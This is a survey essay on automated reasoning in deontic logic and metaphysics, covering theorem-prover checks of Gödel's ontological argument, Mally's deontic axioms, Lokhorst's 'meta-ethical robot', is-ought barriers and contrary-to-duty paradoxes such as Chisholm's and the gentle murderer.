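The rules are consistent, because they have a model in which she never walks out. But if she does walk out, she ought to apologize and therefore ought not to keep away, yet she also ought to keep away. Standard deontic logic (SDL) does not allow both obligations, so the rules imply that she never walks out, even though they were meant to cover what she ought to do if she did.

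A similar model appears in the teaching examples of Benzmüller and colleagues. Jones ought to go to help his neighbours, he ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, and he ought not to tell them if he doesn't go. Nitpick found a model of these duties in which Jones goes and tells them at every world. As intended, the model shows that the duties do not imply that Jones stays at home. It would be poor evidence that the duties make sense when he stays at home, because the model contains no world where he does.

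To check for vacuity, the user can take each principle of the form "if C, then A ought to be" and search for a model of the whole theory in which C holds at some world. In the doctor's case, that would be a model in which she walks out. No such model exists, and a prover can show why by deriving that she never walks out. The same search would have exposed the apparent vacuity in Singh's formalization of Kant, which had passed its consistency check.

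The user should also ask for a model in which some act is permitted and another is prohibited. This excludes theories that permit everything or prohibit everything. It doesn't exclude one-world models of SDL, where whatever happens is permitted and whatever doesn't happen is prohibited. The user can exclude those too by requiring that somebody performs the prohibited act.

The doctor's two-world model meets this requirement. In the first world, staying is permitted, walking out is prohibited, and she walks out anyway. A one-world model can't satisfy all three conditions, because its only world would have to be ideal relative to itself, and since she walks out there, walking out would be permitted.

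A more direct test for collapse is to enter "if P, then P is obligatory" as a conjecture and look for a countermodel. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller did this for the logic in which they wrote Gewirth's theory, reading "obligatory" as the actual obligation of Carmo–Jones logic, and Nitpick found a countermodel. It also found one for "if P, then P is necessary". These results concern the logic without Gewirth's principles. Adding axioms can exclude models, including the countermodels that ruled out a collapse, so the tests need to be run again on the finished theory.

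## What did these tools find when they were first turned on philosophical arguments?

Metaphysicians were running their own arguments through theorem provers years before Fuenmayor and Benzmüller formalized Gewirth's. In *Steps Toward a Computational Metaphysics*, Fitelson and Zalta (2006) used Prover9 to prove theorems about situations and possible worlds. They also found an error in a theorem about Plato's Forms that Zalta and F. J. Pelletier had left as an exercise for readers. Paul Oppenheimer and Zalta later used Prover9 to check their three-premise reconstruction of Anselm's argument for the existence of God, and discovered that one of the premises was enough to prove the conclusion.

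Prover9 and Mace4 use first-order logic, which made modal claims awkward to write. The best-known results came from applying higher-order provers to an argument that quantifies over properties throughout.

### Gödel's argument

In spring 1970 the logician Kurt Gödel asked his colleague Dana Scott to preserve some papers in case he died. One was a short sketch of an argument for the existence of God. Scott changed it slightly and presented it in a seminar without permission, and word of the argument spread. In *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, Benzmüller and Scott (2025) compare Scott's version with a fuller 1970 manuscript that turned up among Gödel's papers.

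The argument has one undefined word, "positive", which applies to properties. It also uses "necessarily", written □. The clause for □A is the same as the one for OA, except that R(w, v) now means that v is possible from the standpoint of w, or "accessible" from it. One property necessarily implies another if, at every accessible world, everything that has the first has the second. Four of Gödel's axioms are:

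- Of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive.
- Whatever a positive property necessarily implies is positive.
- A positive property is necessarily positive.
- Necessary existence is positive.

A fifth makes conjunctions of positive properties positive. There are three definitions:

- A being is God-like if it has every positive property.
- A property is an essence of x if it necessarily implies every property that x has.
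- A being has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there is necessarily something that has that essence.

### The contradiction

These axioms and definitions are inconsistent. The derivation is short:

1. Take an empty property, such as being different from oneself. Nothing has it at any world, so it is vacuously true that everything that has it also has any other property you like. The empty property therefore necessarily implies every property, which makes it an essence of everything.
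2. Suppose something had necessary existence. Then at every accessible world something would have each of its essences, including the empty property. That is impossible, so nothing has necessary existence.
3. Necessary existence is now a property that nothing has, so it too necessarily implies every property. Since it is positive, every property is positive.
4. But a property and its negation can't both be positive.

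Step 2 assumes that at least one world is accessible. If none were, every property would necessarily imply every other, so all properties would be positive. The contradiction therefore needs no special assumption about accessibility. It also doesn't need the definition of "God-like", so the fault lies entirely in how Gödel handled essence and existence.

Step 1 works because the definition doesn't require a being to have its own essence. Scott's version adds that requirement: a property is an essence of x if x has it and it necessarily implies every property that x has. Nothing has the empty property, so it is no longer an essence of anything. Scott made the change "for cosmetic reason", according to Benzmüller, Weber and Woltzenlogel-Paleo, without knowing that he was removing a contradiction. Nitpick later confirmed that his axioms are consistent by finding a model with one world and one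 being, which is God-like.

The higher-order prover LEO-II found the contradiction in 2013. In *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2016), Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report that they took a long time to understand the program's refutation and had to reconstruct it in Isabelle. LEO-II found part of the refutation by blind guessing, substituting "being different from oneself" for a property variable.

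The mathematician Timothy Chow called the inconsistency "a minor, fixable bug" in the email thread in which Benzmüller (2022), in *Odifreddi*, said he knew of no earlier report of it. Chow is right that it is easy to fix. The repair takes one clause, which Gödel had included in earlier notes, and nobody knows whether he left it out on purpose in 1970. But people had discussed the argument for about forty years, apparently without noticing the inconsistency. Even Robert Adams, a commentator who had noticed step 1, that a property necessarily false of everything would count as an essence, did not point out the contradiction. A prover may try the property of being different from oneself simply because it has the right type, but readers of an argument about God have little reason to ask what follows from it.

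### Every truth becomes necessary

Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo showed in *Automating Gödel's Ontological Proof of God's Existence with Higher-order Automated Theorem Provers* (2014) that Scott's version of the proof is valid as well as consistent. If a positive property were impossible, it would necessarily imply its own negation, and both would be positive, which the axioms rule out. So every positive property is possible. Scott takes it as an axiom that being God-like is positive, so there could be a God-like being.

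A God-like being has all the positive properties and no others, since if it had any other property it would also have that property's negation. Positive properties are necessarily positive, so God-like beings at all accessible worlds have them too. Being God-like is therefore an essence of any God-like being. Necessary existence is also positive, so a God-like being has it, and therefore a God-like being necessarily exists. The step from "possibly" to "necessarily" requires accessibility to be symmetric, so that if v is accessible from w, then w is accessible from v. If accessibility is unrestricted, Nitpick finds a two-world countermodel.

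The same axioms also have the unwelcome consequence that every truth is necessary. Suppose a doctor walks out. The God-like being then has the property of being such that the doctor walks out. Its essence necessarily implies all its properties, so every God-like being at every accessible world has this one. Each of those worlds contains a God-like being, so the doctor walks out at all of them. She therefore walks out necessarily, and the same reasoning applies to any other truth.

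The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel had already raised this objection, known as modal collapse, and the provers confirmed it. Modal collapse is the analogue of deontic collapse, with "necessarily" in place of "ought". The consistency check couldn't have revealed it, because Nitpick's model has only one world. The collapse comes from Gödel's axioms rather than the underlying logic, since Nitpick finds a two-world countermodel to A → □A once the axioms are removed.

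Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019), in *Computer Science and Metaphysics*, suggest that the premises imply that everything is determined, and perhaps that there is no free will. They describe the collapse as leaving exactly one possible world, but a model can contain several worlds as long as none is accessible from another. The collapse is not necessarily a defect. The philosopher Srećko Kovač argues that Gödel wanted it, and Benzmüller and Scott find that reasonable.

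### What the repairs give up

C. Anthony Anderson avoids the collapse by keeping only half of the first axiom. A property and its negation still can't both be positive, but now neither has to be. He also redefines a God-like being as one whose necessary properties are exactly the positive ones, and changes "essence" to match. The doctor's walking out can then be true of a God-like being without belonging to its essence. In Gödel's version, two God-like beings would share every property and so be identical. Anderson's version loses this uniqueness, because God-like beings can differ in a property when neither it nor its negation is positive.

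Melvin Fitting instead applies "positive" only to properties that the same individuals have in every possible world. This leaves most of Scott's argument unchanged, but it departs from the ordinary meaning of "positive". If honesty is positive in Fitting's sense, then an honest person could not have been dishonest.

For both repairs, Nitpick found that the collapse no longer follows, while the provers still derived the necessary existence of a God-like being. The computer experiments also revealed a connection between the two repairs, which look unrelated. In Scott's version, the positive properties form an ultrafilter, a collection that contains exactly one of each set and its complement, the overlap of any two of its members, and every superset of a member. In Anderson's version, this holds only if each property is replaced by a fixed set of individuals, which is close to what Fitting does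 by definition.

Neither repair defines "positive", and an experiment by Benzmüller and Scott suggests that the axioms do little to fix its meaning. They defined an Evil-like being as one that has every non-positive property. The axioms make such a being impossible, because the empty property, which nothing has, is non-positive. But when they rewrote the axioms in terms of negative properties, the provers derived the necessary existence of an Evil-like being with the same properties as Gödel's God-like one, so the proof did not depend on calling those properties "positive".

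### A paradox in the theory of abstract objects

The next large test was Zalta's own theory of abstract objects, which distinguishes two ways of having a property. Ordinary things *exemplify* their properties, while abstract objects also *encode* properties, roughly as Sherlock Holmes encodes being a detective without being one. In the theory, every condition on properties has an abstract object that encodes exactly the properties meeting it.

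This principle leads to a paradox if definitions of properties may mention encoding freely. Let K be the property of encoding some property that one doesn't exemplify, and let b be an abstract object that encodes only K. If b exemplifies K, then b encodes a property that it doesn't exemplify. That property can only be K, so b doesn't exemplify K. If b doesn't exemplify K, then b encodes a property that it doesn't exemplify, namely K, so b does exemplify K.

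Zalta knew about the paradox and had banned definitions of properties that contain encoding formulas. While encoding the theory in Isabelle, Daniel Kirchner found that the ban did not cover formulas inside descriptions such as "the object that encodes F", so the paradox could return. The repair drops both the ban and the assumption that every such definition names a property. K's definition is now grammatical but names nothing. A definition now names a property unless its condition could hold of one object and fail of another that necessarily exemplifies all the same properties.

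Kirchner had no proof that his embedding was faithful, so theorems proved in it might not follow from the theory's own axioms and rules. He added a layer in which proofs may use only those axioms and rules. Researchers could still use the models to look for new theorems. Zalta had shown that there are at least six properties, but all the models had at least sixteen, and Kirchner and colleagues then proved within the theory that there are at least sixteen.

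### Gödel's argument in 2026

The embedding used for Gödel's argument has a related gap. Modal logic has no names for worlds, but HOL does, so a proof in the embedding can use a property like "being at world w₁". Such a proof is correct in HOL but may not correspond to any proof in the modal logic. For *Proofs Without Nominals* ("nominals" are names for worlds), Benzmüller (2026) wrote a program that looks for such properties in everything a proof substitutes for a variable. He ran it on the 427 facts in the formalization behind his 2025 paper with Scott. It found no names for worlds and cleared 313 of the facts outright. The proofs of the other 114 contained terms introduced by automatic provers that the program could not clear, but each of those facts has another proof that passes.

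The 2026 paper also settles three questions that the 2025 paper left open. All three concern whether the argument still works if accessibility is reflexive and transitive but not necessarily symmetric. One also concerns whether a being's essence is unique when the contradiction is avoided differently, by saying that the empty property implies nothing. The answer is yes in every case, and no condition on accessibility is needed.

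The first proofs relied on a footnote in which Gödel extends the conjunction axiom to "any number of summands", which the usual formalization takes to include zero. Suppose some world has no God-like being. Take a collection of properties that is empty at every world without a God-like being and contains both being God-like and its negation at every world with one. Everything satisfies the conjunction of these properties where the collection is empty, and nothing does elsewhere, so the conjunction amounts to "there is no God-like being". At the world we supposed, the collection has no members, so all its members are trivially positive, and the axiom makes the conjunction positive. But the conjunction necessarily implies not being God-like, so being God-like and not being God-like would both be positive.

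So there is a God-like being at every world, but only because the axiom's condition was met vacuously. Benzmüller thought this was too trivial to convince anyone, and restricted the axiom to conjunctions of at least two different properties. The answers stay the same in the two versions that use Scott's definition of essence. In the third, the proof that a God-like being is possible no longer works under the restriction, unless the special treatment of the empty property is confined to the definition of essence.

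Both Isabelle/HOL and Lean 4 check the theorems, so an error in one system or embedding would go unnoticed only if it also occurred in the other. The countermodels depend mainly on Nitpick, because Lean has no comparable tool.

In July 2026 Benzmüller suggested in a talk that current AI systems might help with the open questions. Proofs followed within a day, but he did not circulate them because they seemed to need names for worlds. He then developed the Lean formalization, the detector and parts of the Isabelle formalization by working continuously with Anthropic's Claude, which also helped him draft the paper. In October Björn Lindheim, working with a group of Claude agents, sent him a proof containing a name for a world that the detector missed. The proof refuted a conjecture in an earlier version of the paper. Lindheim's agents also settled three of the paper's remaining open questions.

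Isabelle and Lean check a proof the same way whether a person or Claude wrote it. They do not check whether the detector searches the right places, and Benzmüller had to correct the detector several times, partly because of outside reviews. The number of facts reported as cleared outright fell from 403 in an earlier version of the paper to 313 in the current one.

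## Can a program tell which deontic logics are acceptable?

Ernst Mally's deontic logic of 1926 is consistent, but it makes every truth obligatory, much as Gödel's axioms make every truth necessary. Logicians have proposed several repairs, and Lokhorst used Mally's system to test whether a program could choose among them.

### Mally's five axioms

Mally came to the subject in 1919, when everybody was talking about self-determination and he wanted to know exactly what the word meant. He decided that ethics needed an axiomatic account of "ought", and added five axioms to classical propositional logic. If "A requires B" is short for A → OB, the axioms are:

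1. If A requires B, and B → C, then A requires C.
2. If A requires B and A requires C, then A requires B ∧ C.
3. A requires B if and only if O(A → B).
4. OU.
5. U does not require ¬U.

U stands for whatever is unconditionally obligatory.

Mally's axioms cause trouble, though they sound harmless in words, because he took "→" to be the material conditional of classical logic. A → B is false only when A is true and B is false, so it holds whenever A is false or B is true, even if the two are unrelated. Lokhorst and colleagues give the example of a thief who ought to go to jail. He is ill, and if he goes to jail, he will die. By axiom 1, the thief ought to die.

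### How "ought" collapses into "is"

The proof that A → OA needs only axioms 1 and 4:

1. Suppose A is true. Then U → A is true, because its "then" part is.
2. OU requires U, since this is just short for OU → OU. By axiom 1, OU therefore requires A, which means that OU → OA.
3. Axiom 4 says that OU is true, so OA is true.

The converse, OA → A, needs axioms 1 and 5:

1. Suppose OA is true and A is false. Then A → ¬U is true, because its "if" part is false.
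2. U requires A, because OA is true. By axiom 1, U therefore requires ¬U.
3. Axiom 5 says that it doesn't. So if OA is true, A must be true.

If the doctor walks out on her patient, then she ought to walk out, and if she ought to stay, then she stays.

Both proofs use axiom 1, and each also needs its other axiom. If every statement counted as obligatory, including the false ones, axioms 1 to 4 would hold but OA → A would not. If nothing counted as obligatory and U were true, axioms 1, 2 and 5 would hold but A → OA would not.

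The axioms are nonetheless consistent, since all five come out true if we read OA as simply A and let U be any truth.

Mally called several consequences of his system surprising, and paraphrased one as "the facts ought to be the case". He thought he had found an interesting notion of correct willing, or willing in accordance with the facts. But the formula A ↔ OA does not appear in his book, and Karl Menger was the first to derive it, in 1939. Menger concluded that Mally's sign for "ought" was superfluous, because one could insert or cancel it anywhere in a formula. He added that this contradicted Mally's own remarks, since Mally had rightly said that "q ought to be or r ought to be" differs from "it ought to be that q or r", and his theory makes them equivalent.

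Menger partly blamed the classical logic underlying the axioms, but one can also blame the axioms themselves. If axiom 1 applied only when B → C is a theorem, the argument about the thief would fail, because it is not a truth of logic that jail will kill him. Stefania Centrone showed in 2013 that making this change and dropping axiom 3 gives essentially standard deontic logic (SDL).

### Lokhorst's robot

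Lokhorst agreed with Menger. In *Ernst Mally's Deontik (1926)*, Lokhorst (1999) had already argued that the strangeness came less from Mally's informal principles than from the propositional logic in which he wrote them. The imaginary "meta-ethical robot" of 2011 therefore keeps Mally's five axioms and varies the underlying logic, and with it the meaning of "→". Lokhorst ran the prover Prover9 and the model finders Mace4 and MaGIC on the formulas that such a robot would test.

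He used seven logics:

- S° is a weak logic of strict implication, in which A → B means that B is true *necessarily* if A is.
- Ł is Łukasiewicz's infinite-valued logic, in which statements can be true to a degree.
- H is intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false.
- R is a relevance logic.
- RM, RM3 and KR each add axioms to R. KR adds the principle that a contradiction implies everything.

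S° and Ł are useful because they are weak. All of C. I. Lewis's well-known systems of strict implication contain S°, so anything that follows from Mally's axioms in S° also follows in those systems. Łukasiewicz's finite-valued logics, including ordinary two-valued logic, contain Ł in the same way. An unwanted theorem that rules out S° or Ł therefore rules out many stronger logics too.

The robot's monitor tests a logic with four formulas. Three are unwanted: A → OA, OA → A, and O(A ∨ B) → (OA ∨ OB). The last would mean that if the doctor ought to tell the patient or the relatives, at least one of these acts is obligatory by itself, so she can't freely choose between them. The wanted formula is SDL's principle D, that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. The monitor accepts a logic once a model finder has refuted all three unwanted formulas and the prover has proved D. It rejects the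 logic as soon as the prover proves an unwanted formula or the model finder refutes D.

In the results table, "+" means the formula is provable from Mally's axioms in that logic, and "−" means it is not.

| Formula | S° | Ł | H | R | RM | RM3 | KR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → OA (unwanted) | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| OA → A (unwanted) | + | + | − | − | − | + | − |
| O(A ∨ B) → (OA ∨ OB) (unwanted) | + | + | − | − | + | + | − |
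| D: OA → ¬O¬A (wanted) | + | + | + | − | − | + | + |

Only KR passes.

The hand proofs explain part of the pattern. The proof of A → OA begins by inferring U → A from A. This step is invalid in relevance logics, since U may have nothing to do with A, but it is valid in intuitionistic logic, so A → OA is still provable in H. In H, the proof of OA → A shows only that A is not false, and intuitionistic logic does not allow us to infer from this that A is true.

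R avoids all three unwanted formulas and fails only because it can't prove D. KR can, because of its extra principle. Roughly, if A were both obligatory and forbidden, axiom 2 would make the contradiction A ∧ ¬A obligatory. In KR a contradiction implies everything, so U would require ¬U, which axiom 5 rules out.

Most of the proofs were quick, but Prover9 took several hours to prove A → OA and OA → A in Ł. Lokhorst printed the derivations, about a hundred lines each, to show that nobody should do this kind of reasoning without a computer. A → OA, at least, is easier to prove than this suggests, because the three-step proof given above also works in Ł, which has A → (B → A) as its first axiom. Prover9's proof is long because the program started from the axioms alone and had to derive ordinary facts about "and" and "if" along the way. The programs also needed some human ingenuity to refute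 the formula about "or" in H.

KR, like R, is undecidable, so a robot that used it for everyday moral reasoning could still encounter a question for which its search never ends.

### Who sets the standard?

Lokhorst took the four criteria from Mally and his commentators. The program therefore checked which logics had faults that people had already found.

The verdict depends heavily on that list. Besides KR, R would pass if D were not required, and H would pass if A → OA were not banned. Some philosophers give up D because they believe in genuine moral dilemmas. If they moved D to the unwanted formulas, the same table would lead them to select R and reject KR. The program provides no evidence on whether they would be right to do so.

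Lokhorst's robot can only exchange the background logic, so it can't find some systems that pass all four tests. For example, someone who likes R but wants D could add D as a sixth axiom. Everything provable in that system is also provable from Mally's axioms in KR, so none of the unwanted formulas is provable. The system also avoids the principle that a contradiction implies everything, which relevance logicians usually reject. Alan Anderson's relevant deontic logic of the 1960s has D as an axiom. The robot also can't find SDL, which passes all four tests despite its well-known trouble with duties that arise from broken duties.

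When the paper appeared, one reader called the work mechanized metalogic rather than mechanized metaethics, and another pointed out that a logic could pass the four tests and still make murder obligatory. SDL, for example, still passes when we add the axiom that the doctor ought to lie to her patients.

In Lokhorst's defence, a deontic logic is supposed to be neutral about which acts are obligatory, and one that ruled out a duty to lie would already be a moral theory. Testing a system against judgments one is confident of is also a normal way of doing moral philosophy. But philosophers sometimes respond to a conflict by giving up the judgment instead of the system, and the robot cannot do that because its criteria are fixed. "Metalogic" seems a better name for what the program does, and the metaethical part, if there is one, is the choice of criteria.

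The ranking of two logics can depend on the criterion used to compare them. Lokhorst and colleagues count how often two repairs of Mally's logic disagree with his own expectations about which formulas should be provable. The repair based on R has 12 mismatches, and one close to SDL has 20. They still say the second agrees better with Mally's general outlook, because it keeps classical logic.

Later researchers have kept the test formulas but left the choice of logic to a person, as Singh did with Kant and as Benzmüller and colleagues recommend in LogiKEy. Researchers also still work on relevance-based deontic logics by hand. In *Relevant Deontic Logic Reconsidered*, Standefer (2026) criticizes earlier systems, proposes weaker ones, and asks whether they should include the principle that "ought" implies "can".

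### From "is" to "ought"

Lokhorst's further criterion bans inferences from "is" to "ought". Under it, the robot would reject any logic that proves a formula of the form A → OB or A → ¬OB in which A and B contain neither O nor U. He reports that R is the only one of the seven logics that meets this criterion when combined with Mally's axioms. KR fails because it proves (A ∧ ¬A) → OB. But R has already failed on D, so if the robot applied this criterion along with the other four, it would reject every logic on its list.

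In 2011, he had good reason to doubt that a computer could establish this. Prover9 can prove a single formula and a model finder can refute one, but this criterion covers infinitely many formulas, so it requires a general argument.

SDL shows what such an argument looks like. Two trivial cases have to be set aside: contradictory premises, from which everything follows, and conclusions that are theorems already, such as "the doctor ought to stay or not stay". The rest of the proof takes four steps:

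1. Take some premises that contain no "ought" and don't contradict one another, such as "the doctor walked out". Some possible arrangement of the facts makes them true.
2. Take a conclusion built entirely from ought-statements that is not a theorem, such as "she ought to apologize". Since it isn't a theorem, it is false at some world w in some model.
3. Add a new world to that model. Give it the facts from step 1 and the same ideal worlds as w.
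4. The premises are true at the new world, because they depend only on its facts. The conclusion is false there, because it depends only on the ideal worlds, and these are the same as before. So the conclusion does not follow from the premises.

In *Is, Ought, and Cut*, Gratzl and Pavlović (2023) prove this for SDL and three weaker logics, two of which allow an act to be both obligatory and forbidden. They study the form of proofs instead of building models. In their calculi, anything provable has a proof in which every formula is part of the premises or the conclusion, so the proof doesn't need any other formula that might link the facts to the duties.

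The result covers only pure cases. The mixed statement "she walked out or she ought to apologize" follows from "she walked out", and together with "she did not walk out" it implies that she ought to apologize. If the mixed statement counts as normative, the first inference goes from "is" to "ought", and if it counts as descriptive, the second one does. Gratzl and Pavlović therefore classify such statements as neither normative nor descriptive.

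Even the pure cases depend on which words count as descriptive. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, objects that "A is necessary" is descriptive and entails "A is obligatory". This inference holds in any logic where every ideal world is a possible world. Carmo–Jones logic avoids it for actual obligations, because nothing unavoidable can be an actual obligation. But then "A is unavoidable" implies "A is not an actual obligation", which is also a step from a descriptive premise to a normative conclusion.

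Gratzl and Pavlović wrote their proof of the gap by hand, and nobody appears to have published a machine-checked one. A machine-checked proof would need a deep embedding, because a shallow embedding does not distinguish descriptive formulas from normative ones. Writing one should be a small job today, since the AI systems that answered open questions about Gödel's argument in 2026 would probably need little help with the four steps above.

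### June Ku's project

In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019), June Ku also tries to make metaethics computable. Ku aims to specify, in code, an AI goal that would follow from what people value, by answering philosophical questions about what mental states and moral terms refer to. The project has little in common with Lokhorst's experiment, since it doesn't test axioms for "ought".

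Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including the human brains in it. Given these, the AI works out what each brain believes and values. It first looks for a decision algorithm that matches the brain's causal structure and gives the most compact description of its behaviour. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, it then derives a rational utility function for each brain, a measure of how good different outcomes are by that person's own standards. It restates these functions in terms of the things in the world they are about, so they can be compared, and then combines them into something like their centre of gravity.

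Ku has published the code and calls the details an initial prototype. Its assumptions make it impossible to run on a real brain. One commenter thought the approach wouldn't work in practice but might be useful as a model of the ideal.

Another worry is that a metaethical theory written into a machine might be wrong, with no way to correct it. In *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, Ku replies that we should be able to use the theory of meaning to check whether our concept of "ought" matches the theory in the program. This check is harder than any of Lokhorst's because it depends on getting the meaning of "ought" right, which Lokhorst didn't need to know to settle whether D is provable.

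## Why do duties that arise from broken duties make formal theories inconsistent?

Standard deontic logic (SDL) passes all four of Lokhorst's tests, but it fails on duties that apply only when someone has broken another duty. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations. They are common in morality and law: people who break a promise should apologize, and people who return a library book late must pay a fine. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that SDL has no good way to express them, using four sentences:

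- It ought to be that Jones goes to help his neighbours.
- It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
- If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
- He does not go.

All four could easily be true together, and none seems to follow from the other three. A faithful formalization should keep them consistent and logically independent.

### The contradiction

Let g stand for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming". The most literal translation is then Og, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t and ¬g. In SDL this leads to a contradiction:

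1. By principle K, O(g → t) and Og imply Ot, so Jones ought to tell them.
2. ¬g → O¬t and ¬g imply O¬t, so Jones ought not to tell them.
3. By principle D, nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

SDL has only one set of ideal worlds for Jones, and he goes in all of them. The duty not to tell is about the best he can do if he stays at home, but SDL can express it only as a claim about those same ideal worlds, where he is on his way and his neighbours should be expecting him.

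The theory has a model if we remove the fact that Jones stays at home. But the three duties then imply that he goes, just as the doctor's rules implied that she never walks out.

### Moving the "ought"

The "ought" governs the whole conditional in O(g → t), which logicians call wide scope, but only the "then" part in ¬g → O¬t, which they call narrow scope. Each of Chisholm's two conditionals could have either scope, which gives four translations. Benzmüller and colleagues report in their 2026 teaching guide what Isabelle's tools find when students test all four. The last column of the table adds what each translation implies about telling.

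| "If he goes, he tells" | "If he doesn't go, he doesn't tell" | Fault | Duty about telling |
|---|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | The sentences are inconsistent | To tell and not to tell |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | O(¬g → ¬t) follows from Og | To tell |
| g → Ot | ¬g → O¬t | g → Ot follows from ¬g | Not to tell |
| g → Ot | O(¬g → ¬t) | Both of these redundancies | None |

The redundant sentences are vacuously true. Jones goes in every ideal world, so any conditional that begins "if he doesn't go" holds in all of them. That makes O(¬g → ¬t) true, but it also makes O(¬g → t) true, which is the opposite of what Chisholm meant. In the actual world Jones doesn't go, so g → Ot and g → O¬t are both true as well.

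Only the third translation gives the right answer about telling, but it has the further fault of implying that Jones ought to go without telling anyone, because Og and O¬t together imply O(g ∧ ¬t). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* calls this kind of result the pragmatic oddity. In its example, the corresponding conclusion is that you ought to keep your promise and also apologize for not keeping it.

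One could also keep the literal translation and give up D, as some believers in moral dilemmas already do. The sentences would then be consistent, but Jones would still have a duty to tell and a duty not to. No world can satisfy both, so no world would be ideal from his standpoint, and everything would be obligatory, including things that have nothing to do with his neighbours. This result is called deontic explosion. Besides, Jones does not seem to be in a dilemma, since if he isn't going, he shouldn't tell them he is.

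In *Dyadic Standard Deontic Logic*, a handout for students, van der Torre, Parent and Sun use a stronger "if", writing the two conditionals as □(g → Ot) and □(¬g → O¬t), where □ means "it is settled that". The four sentences are now consistent, and none follows from the rest. However, this version doesn't imply that Jones ideally goes and tells. If we add that by replacing the first two sentences with "Jones ought to go and tell them", the contradiction returns. The handout also considers separate "ought" operators for original duties and for duties of repair. But each further step would need another operator, since Jones should presumably apologize if he tells his neighbours he is coming and then stays at home, and there may be something else he should do if he doesn't apologize.

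### The gentle murderer

In 1984 James William Forrester published a puzzle with a single conditional duty. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, John Doe ought not to kill his mother, but if he does kill her, he ought to kill her gently. He does kill her.

Let k stand for "Doe kills his mother" and m for "Doe murders her gently". The premises are O¬k, k → Om and k, and the last two imply Om. Nobody can murder a person gently without killing her, so k is true in every world where m is. In SDL, anything an obligatory act entails is also obligatory, so Om implies Ok. Doe therefore ought to kill his mother, which contradicts O¬k given D.

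This puzzle exposes faults that Chisholm's doesn't. Jones could go unannounced, so his duties to go and not to tell are compatible, and the third translation and the version with □ are consistent. Doe's duties conflict because he cannot kill gently without killing. Any translation that lets us infer Om from the fact that he kills her will therefore produce a contradiction in SDL, however strong its "if" is. This includes reading the conditional as "if he were to kill her, he would be obliged to do it gently". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts such counterfactual readings among the most plausible solutions to its promise example.

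According to Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, Forrester's own version has O(k → m) as its second premise and uses an extra principle that allows the step from O(A → B) to A → OB. SDL does not contain this principle, and adding it would produce a contradiction too easily. If B is a contradiction, O(A → B) means the same as O¬A, so if someone did a forbidden thing A, the principle would make a contradiction obligatory, which SDL excludes. Nobody could then break a duty, and Doe's crime would contradict O¬k whether he was gentle or not. The version that starts from k → Om is therefore a better test.

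Forrester suspected the rule that derives Ok from Om. *Forrester's Paradox* (2010) quotes his admission that without it standard deontic logic (SDL) "must be in a bad way", and argues that the paradox is much less deep than he thought. Joaquin also rejects the rule, arguing that duties attach to imperatives such as "clean your room" and not to statements of fact. His counterexample is that "if Amanda's room is dirty, she cleans it" does not imply "if her room ought to be dirty, she ought to clean it". But SDL applies the rule only to conditionals that are theorems, and the one about Amanda's room is not a theorem. Doe's case is harder to dismiss, because gentle murder does entail killing.

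### An experiment with data-protection law

Benzmüller and Parent found Chisholm's pattern in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The first two of their norms come from the regulation and the third from a company's agreement with its customer:

- The company ought to process personal data lawfully, for example with the person's consent.
- If it has processed data unlawfully, it ought to erase them.
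- It ought to be that if it processes the data lawfully, it keeps them.
- It has processed some data unlawfully.

If l means "the company processes the data lawfully" and e means "it erases them", these become Ol, ¬l → Oe, O(l → ¬e) and ¬l. These formulas are the literal translation of Chisholm's sentences, with l in place of g and ¬e in place of t.

Benzmüller and Parent also declared an unrelated proposition, that someone kills the boss, to see whether it would become obligatory. When they used SDL, Nitpick found no model that satisfied both the norms and the fact, and four automatic provers derived a contradiction. The provers then proved that the company ought to erase the data, that it ought not to, and that someone ought to kill the boss.

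Everything follows from the contradiction, including the duty to kill the boss. Giving up D would remove the contradiction, but deontic explosion would still make killing him obligatory.

In Carmo–Jones logic, Nitpick found a model of the same text, and the provers failed to derive a contradiction from it. The provers still proved that the company ought to erase the data. Nitpick found a countermodel to the duty to keep the data, and the tools also rejected the duty to kill the boss.

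Carmo–Jones logic avoids the contradiction because principle K fails in it. In SDL, Ol and O(l → ¬e) imply O¬e. In Carmo–Jones logic, the function ob can return "true" for l and for l → ¬e without returning "true" for ¬e. Benzmüller and Parent likewise attribute the change to this kind of semantics. Conditional obligation doesn't explain the result, because the norms in this experiment contain only the unconditional OA, which abbreviates O(A|⊤). The experiment shows that SDL is a poor choice for such norms, but to see what conditional obligation contributes, we have to write the duty to erase as O(e|¬l).

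### Ranking the worlds

In SDL a world is either ideal or not. System E instead ranks worlds by how good they are. As Parent and Benzmüller (2024), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, define it, O(A|B) is true when A holds in all the best worlds where B holds. A world where B holds is one of the best if it is at least as good as every other such world and as itself. (They also consider a second definition, which gives different results when some worlds are not comparable.)

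Chisholm's duties become Og, O(t|g) and O(¬t|¬g). Van der Torre and colleagues suggest this ranking, from best to worst:

1. Jones goes and tells them.
2. He goes without telling them.
3. He neither goes nor tells them.
4. He tells them and doesn't go.

Jones goes in the best world of all, so Og is true. In the best world where he goes, he tells them, so O(t|g) is true. In the best world where he doesn't go, he doesn't tell them, so O(¬t|¬g) is true. If the actual world is 3 or 4, all four of Chisholm's sentences are true, so they are consistent.

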